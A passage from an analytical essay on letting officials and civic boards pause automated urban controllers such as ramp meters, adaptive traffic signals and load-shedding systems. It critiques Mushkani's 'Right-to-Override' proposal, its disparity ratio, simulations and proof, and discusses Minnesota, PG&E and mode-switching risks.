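| New rule, nearest neighbours only | 1,936 hours | 272 seconds | 43,749 |
| New rule, three neighbours each way | 1,479 hours | 259 seconds | 40,798 |

With the last version, 9% fewer vehicles set off than with no metering, although Riehl and colleagues prefer it and say it preserves throughput. A vehicle that never gets onto the road may add nothing to the total delay. The version that uses only the nearest neighbours is better evidence, because only 3% fewer vehicles set off and it beats ALINEA on both total delay and the worst-off ramp. Both versions assume that the ramps have room for the queues, but many real ramps don't.

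### A standing right to override

Minnesota had to pass a new law to stop its ramp meters, after drivers had been queuing at them for years. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a permanent procedure that would let certain people pause a controller once evidence of harm passed an agreed threshold.

One of the main measures is the disparity ratio:

disparity ratio = (harm to a group ÷ its baseline) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline)

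In a power shortage, the harm is the energy people go without and the baseline is the energy they wanted. If customers with medical needs lose 10 of the 50 megawatt-hours they wanted, and everyone else loses 10 of 100, the losses are 20% and 10%, and the ratio is 2. Mushkani suggests a threshold of 1.2. Other triggers include an accessibility failure of more than 30 minutes in a day and, for traffic signals, a median pedestrian wait of more than 60 seconds near sensitive sites. Mushkani offers these numbers as examples and wants each city to deliberate over its own.

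| Who can order a pause | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| The operator on duty | Immediate danger to people or equipment | 4 hours |
| A designated city official | Equity, accessibility or service quality past its threshold | 72 hours |
| A civic board that includes community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident could ask for a pause, but only these three could order one. Each pause would come with a public notice, a log and a report afterwards.

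A pause would move the system to a simpler fallback mode rather than switch it off, and engineers would have tested that mode beforehand in drills and simulations. For traffic signals, the fallback is a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle, a pedestrian red of at most 60 seconds and priority for buses on chosen routes. For a power shortage, it is a schedule of rotating outages that limits the disparity between groups and spares feeders serving places such as clinics. Minnesota's flashing yellow met the same need because it was a mode drivers already used every day.

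### What the simulations test

Mushkani simulated a day of load shedding and a grid of 16 junctions.

| Measure | Original controller | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy cut | 76.5 MWh | 76.5 MWh |
| Cut to protected customers | 49.7 MWh | 14.2 MWh |
| Cut to everyone else | 26.8 MWh | 62.3 MWh |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
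| Average deviation from the planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

In a third simulation, an override kept the heating on for older people at a community centre in the evening. It spared them two uncomfortable hours and raised the building's energy use by about 1%.

These results are little evidence of how much a real city would gain. All the data are synthetic, and the original load-shedding controller used costs that put the protected customers at a disadvantage, which left a lot of room for improvement. City staff and community groups helped choose the measures and fallbacks, but they supplied no operating records and endorsed none of the thresholds.

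Mushkani also offers a proof that the disparity ratio stays below its threshold during a pause. The proof assumes a fallback that keeps the ratio below the threshold at every step, so its conclusion nearly restates the rule. The guarantee for the whole period holds if the two groups' demand rises and falls together, but it can fail if their demand peaks at different times. Suppose both groups lose half their power in the first hour and none in the second. The protected group wants 20 megawatt-hours in each hour, while everyone else wants 20 in the first and 80 in the second. The ratio is 1 in the only hour with cuts. Over both hours, the protected group loses 10 of 40 megawatt-hours (25%) and everyone else loses 10 of 100 (10%), so the ratio is 2.5.

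Nobody deliberates in these simulations. The software switches to the fallback when a number crosses a threshold, so the override is a second automatic controller. The experiments compare ways of running a grid or a junction, but they can't show whether a civic board would act in time or choose well.

In the traffic result, the fallback saves the average pedestrian 48 seconds and delays the average vehicle by 6. Total waiting falls as long as there are fewer than about eight people in vehicles, not counting bus passengers, for every pedestrian. A city that likes this tradeoff should adopt the fallback as its normal timing rather than wait for an override. An override is more useful where the harm appears only after the system is running, as it did with Pittsburgh's signals.

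### Holding a policy, not a relay

Even the fastest of these pauses is far too slow to stop a single automatic disconnection. Britain's 2019 outage ended before an official could have read the evidence. The disparity ratio adds to the delay because it can't measure harm until people have lost power.

A pause can still change the policy for the next disconnection. A board could order a network company to move some feeders out of the first block its relays disconnect, or to rotate the blocks every year. It should not be able to order the company to keep every feeder connected, because without load shedding everyone may lose power.

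PG&E's fast-trip settings are a harder case. The repeated outages of 2021 lasted months, long enough for a 30-day hold, but the obvious fallback is the older, slower setting, which would bring back the fire risk. The board would do better to keep the fast-trip settings and order the company to provide batteries, more patrol crews or smaller switching sections. Mushkani's civic holds already require a plan to reduce the harm, and for protective equipment that plan may be more useful than the hold.

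Adaptive traffic signals and ramp meters suit this kind of override much better because they make thousands of small decisions whose harm builds up over weeks, and most of these systems have a safe mode that drivers already know.

### Changing modes in an emergency

The most serious safety objection is that changing the rules is risky while a grid is under strain. In the earlier two-feeder example, switching from the optimiser's cut to a proportional one moves 6 megawatts of the cut from feeder A to feeder B. If staff reconnect 6 megawatts on A a minute before they disconnect 6 on B, the grid is 6 megawatts short for that minute and may have no reserve to cover the gap. Cutting B first avoids this but briefly leaves more people without power than necessary.

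Traffic systems have a milder version of the problem. When waits on the ramps exceed Minnesota's limit, the software has to give up much of its control over the motorway, which tends to happen when traffic is heaviest. *A Dynamic-Zone-Based Coordinated Ramp-Metering Algorithm With Queue Constraints for Minnesota's Freeways* describes a design meant partly to speed up recovery after long waits have disabled the metering.

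A system can also switch back and forth between its original controller and the fallback. If a disparity ratio of 1.21 triggers the fallback, and the fallback lowers it to 1.19, the original controller could resume and raise it again. Engineers usually prevent this by setting separate thresholds for starting and stopping. Minnesota's meters start when traffic averages more than 33.3 vehicles per lane-mile over two minutes, but normally begin to shut down only when it averages less than 27.75 over ten minutes. Mushkani's minimal software configuration sets a maximum length for each pause, but no minimum length and no separate threshold for returning to the original controller.

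One reply is to let only the duty operator change modes during a declared emergency, and to make any other hold wait until conditions are calm. For traffic signals, this would do little harm. For load shedding, it would rule out civic holds almost entirely while cuts are under way, because operators cut customers off only in emergencies. The board would then have to examine the feeder lists and order any changes before the next winter. That seems acceptable, provided the company has to answer by a fixed date and can't keep citing new emergencies to delay.

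### Who would use the power

A right to stop a controller is most useful to people who have the time to ask for it. Mushkani acknowledges that a real scheme would have to guard against "strategic overrides". Drivers stuck on one ramp know what is delaying them and can organise. The long-distance commuters who save a few minutes because of the ramp meter probably don't know that it helps them. A civic board would abolish the meter if it heard only from the ramp drivers, and would leave the 20-minute queue in place if it heard only from the engineers.

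Minnesota faced pressure from MnDOT's engineers and from a campaign to scrap the meters. streets.mn reports that the engineers strongly resisted outside analysis, and that the study excluded many of them, along with the university researchers whose work MnDOT had funded. Surveys of a random sample of travellers and of people from the test corridors found that only a minority wanted the meters scrapped. A standing board could run similar surveys and fill some of its seats by lottery.

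Thresholds also make capture harder, since a group would need evidence of harm as well as loud complaints. But someone has to decide which groups the disparity ratio covers. In the load-shedding simulation, the override more than doubled the cuts to everyone outside the protected group. If that group comes from a utility's list of medical customers, the extra cuts will also fall on some people who should have been on the list, like the households with wells that PG&E could not identify. Anyone requesting a pause should therefore state who would lose from it, and the board should publish the effects on those people as well.

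Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad decision because it lapses unless someone renews it in public. Operators' existing overrides should work the same way. According to IRIS's *Ramp Meters*, an operator's lock that keeps a meter on in Minnesota expires after 5 or 30 minutes, depending on the reason, but a lock that keeps a meter off lasts until somebody removes it.
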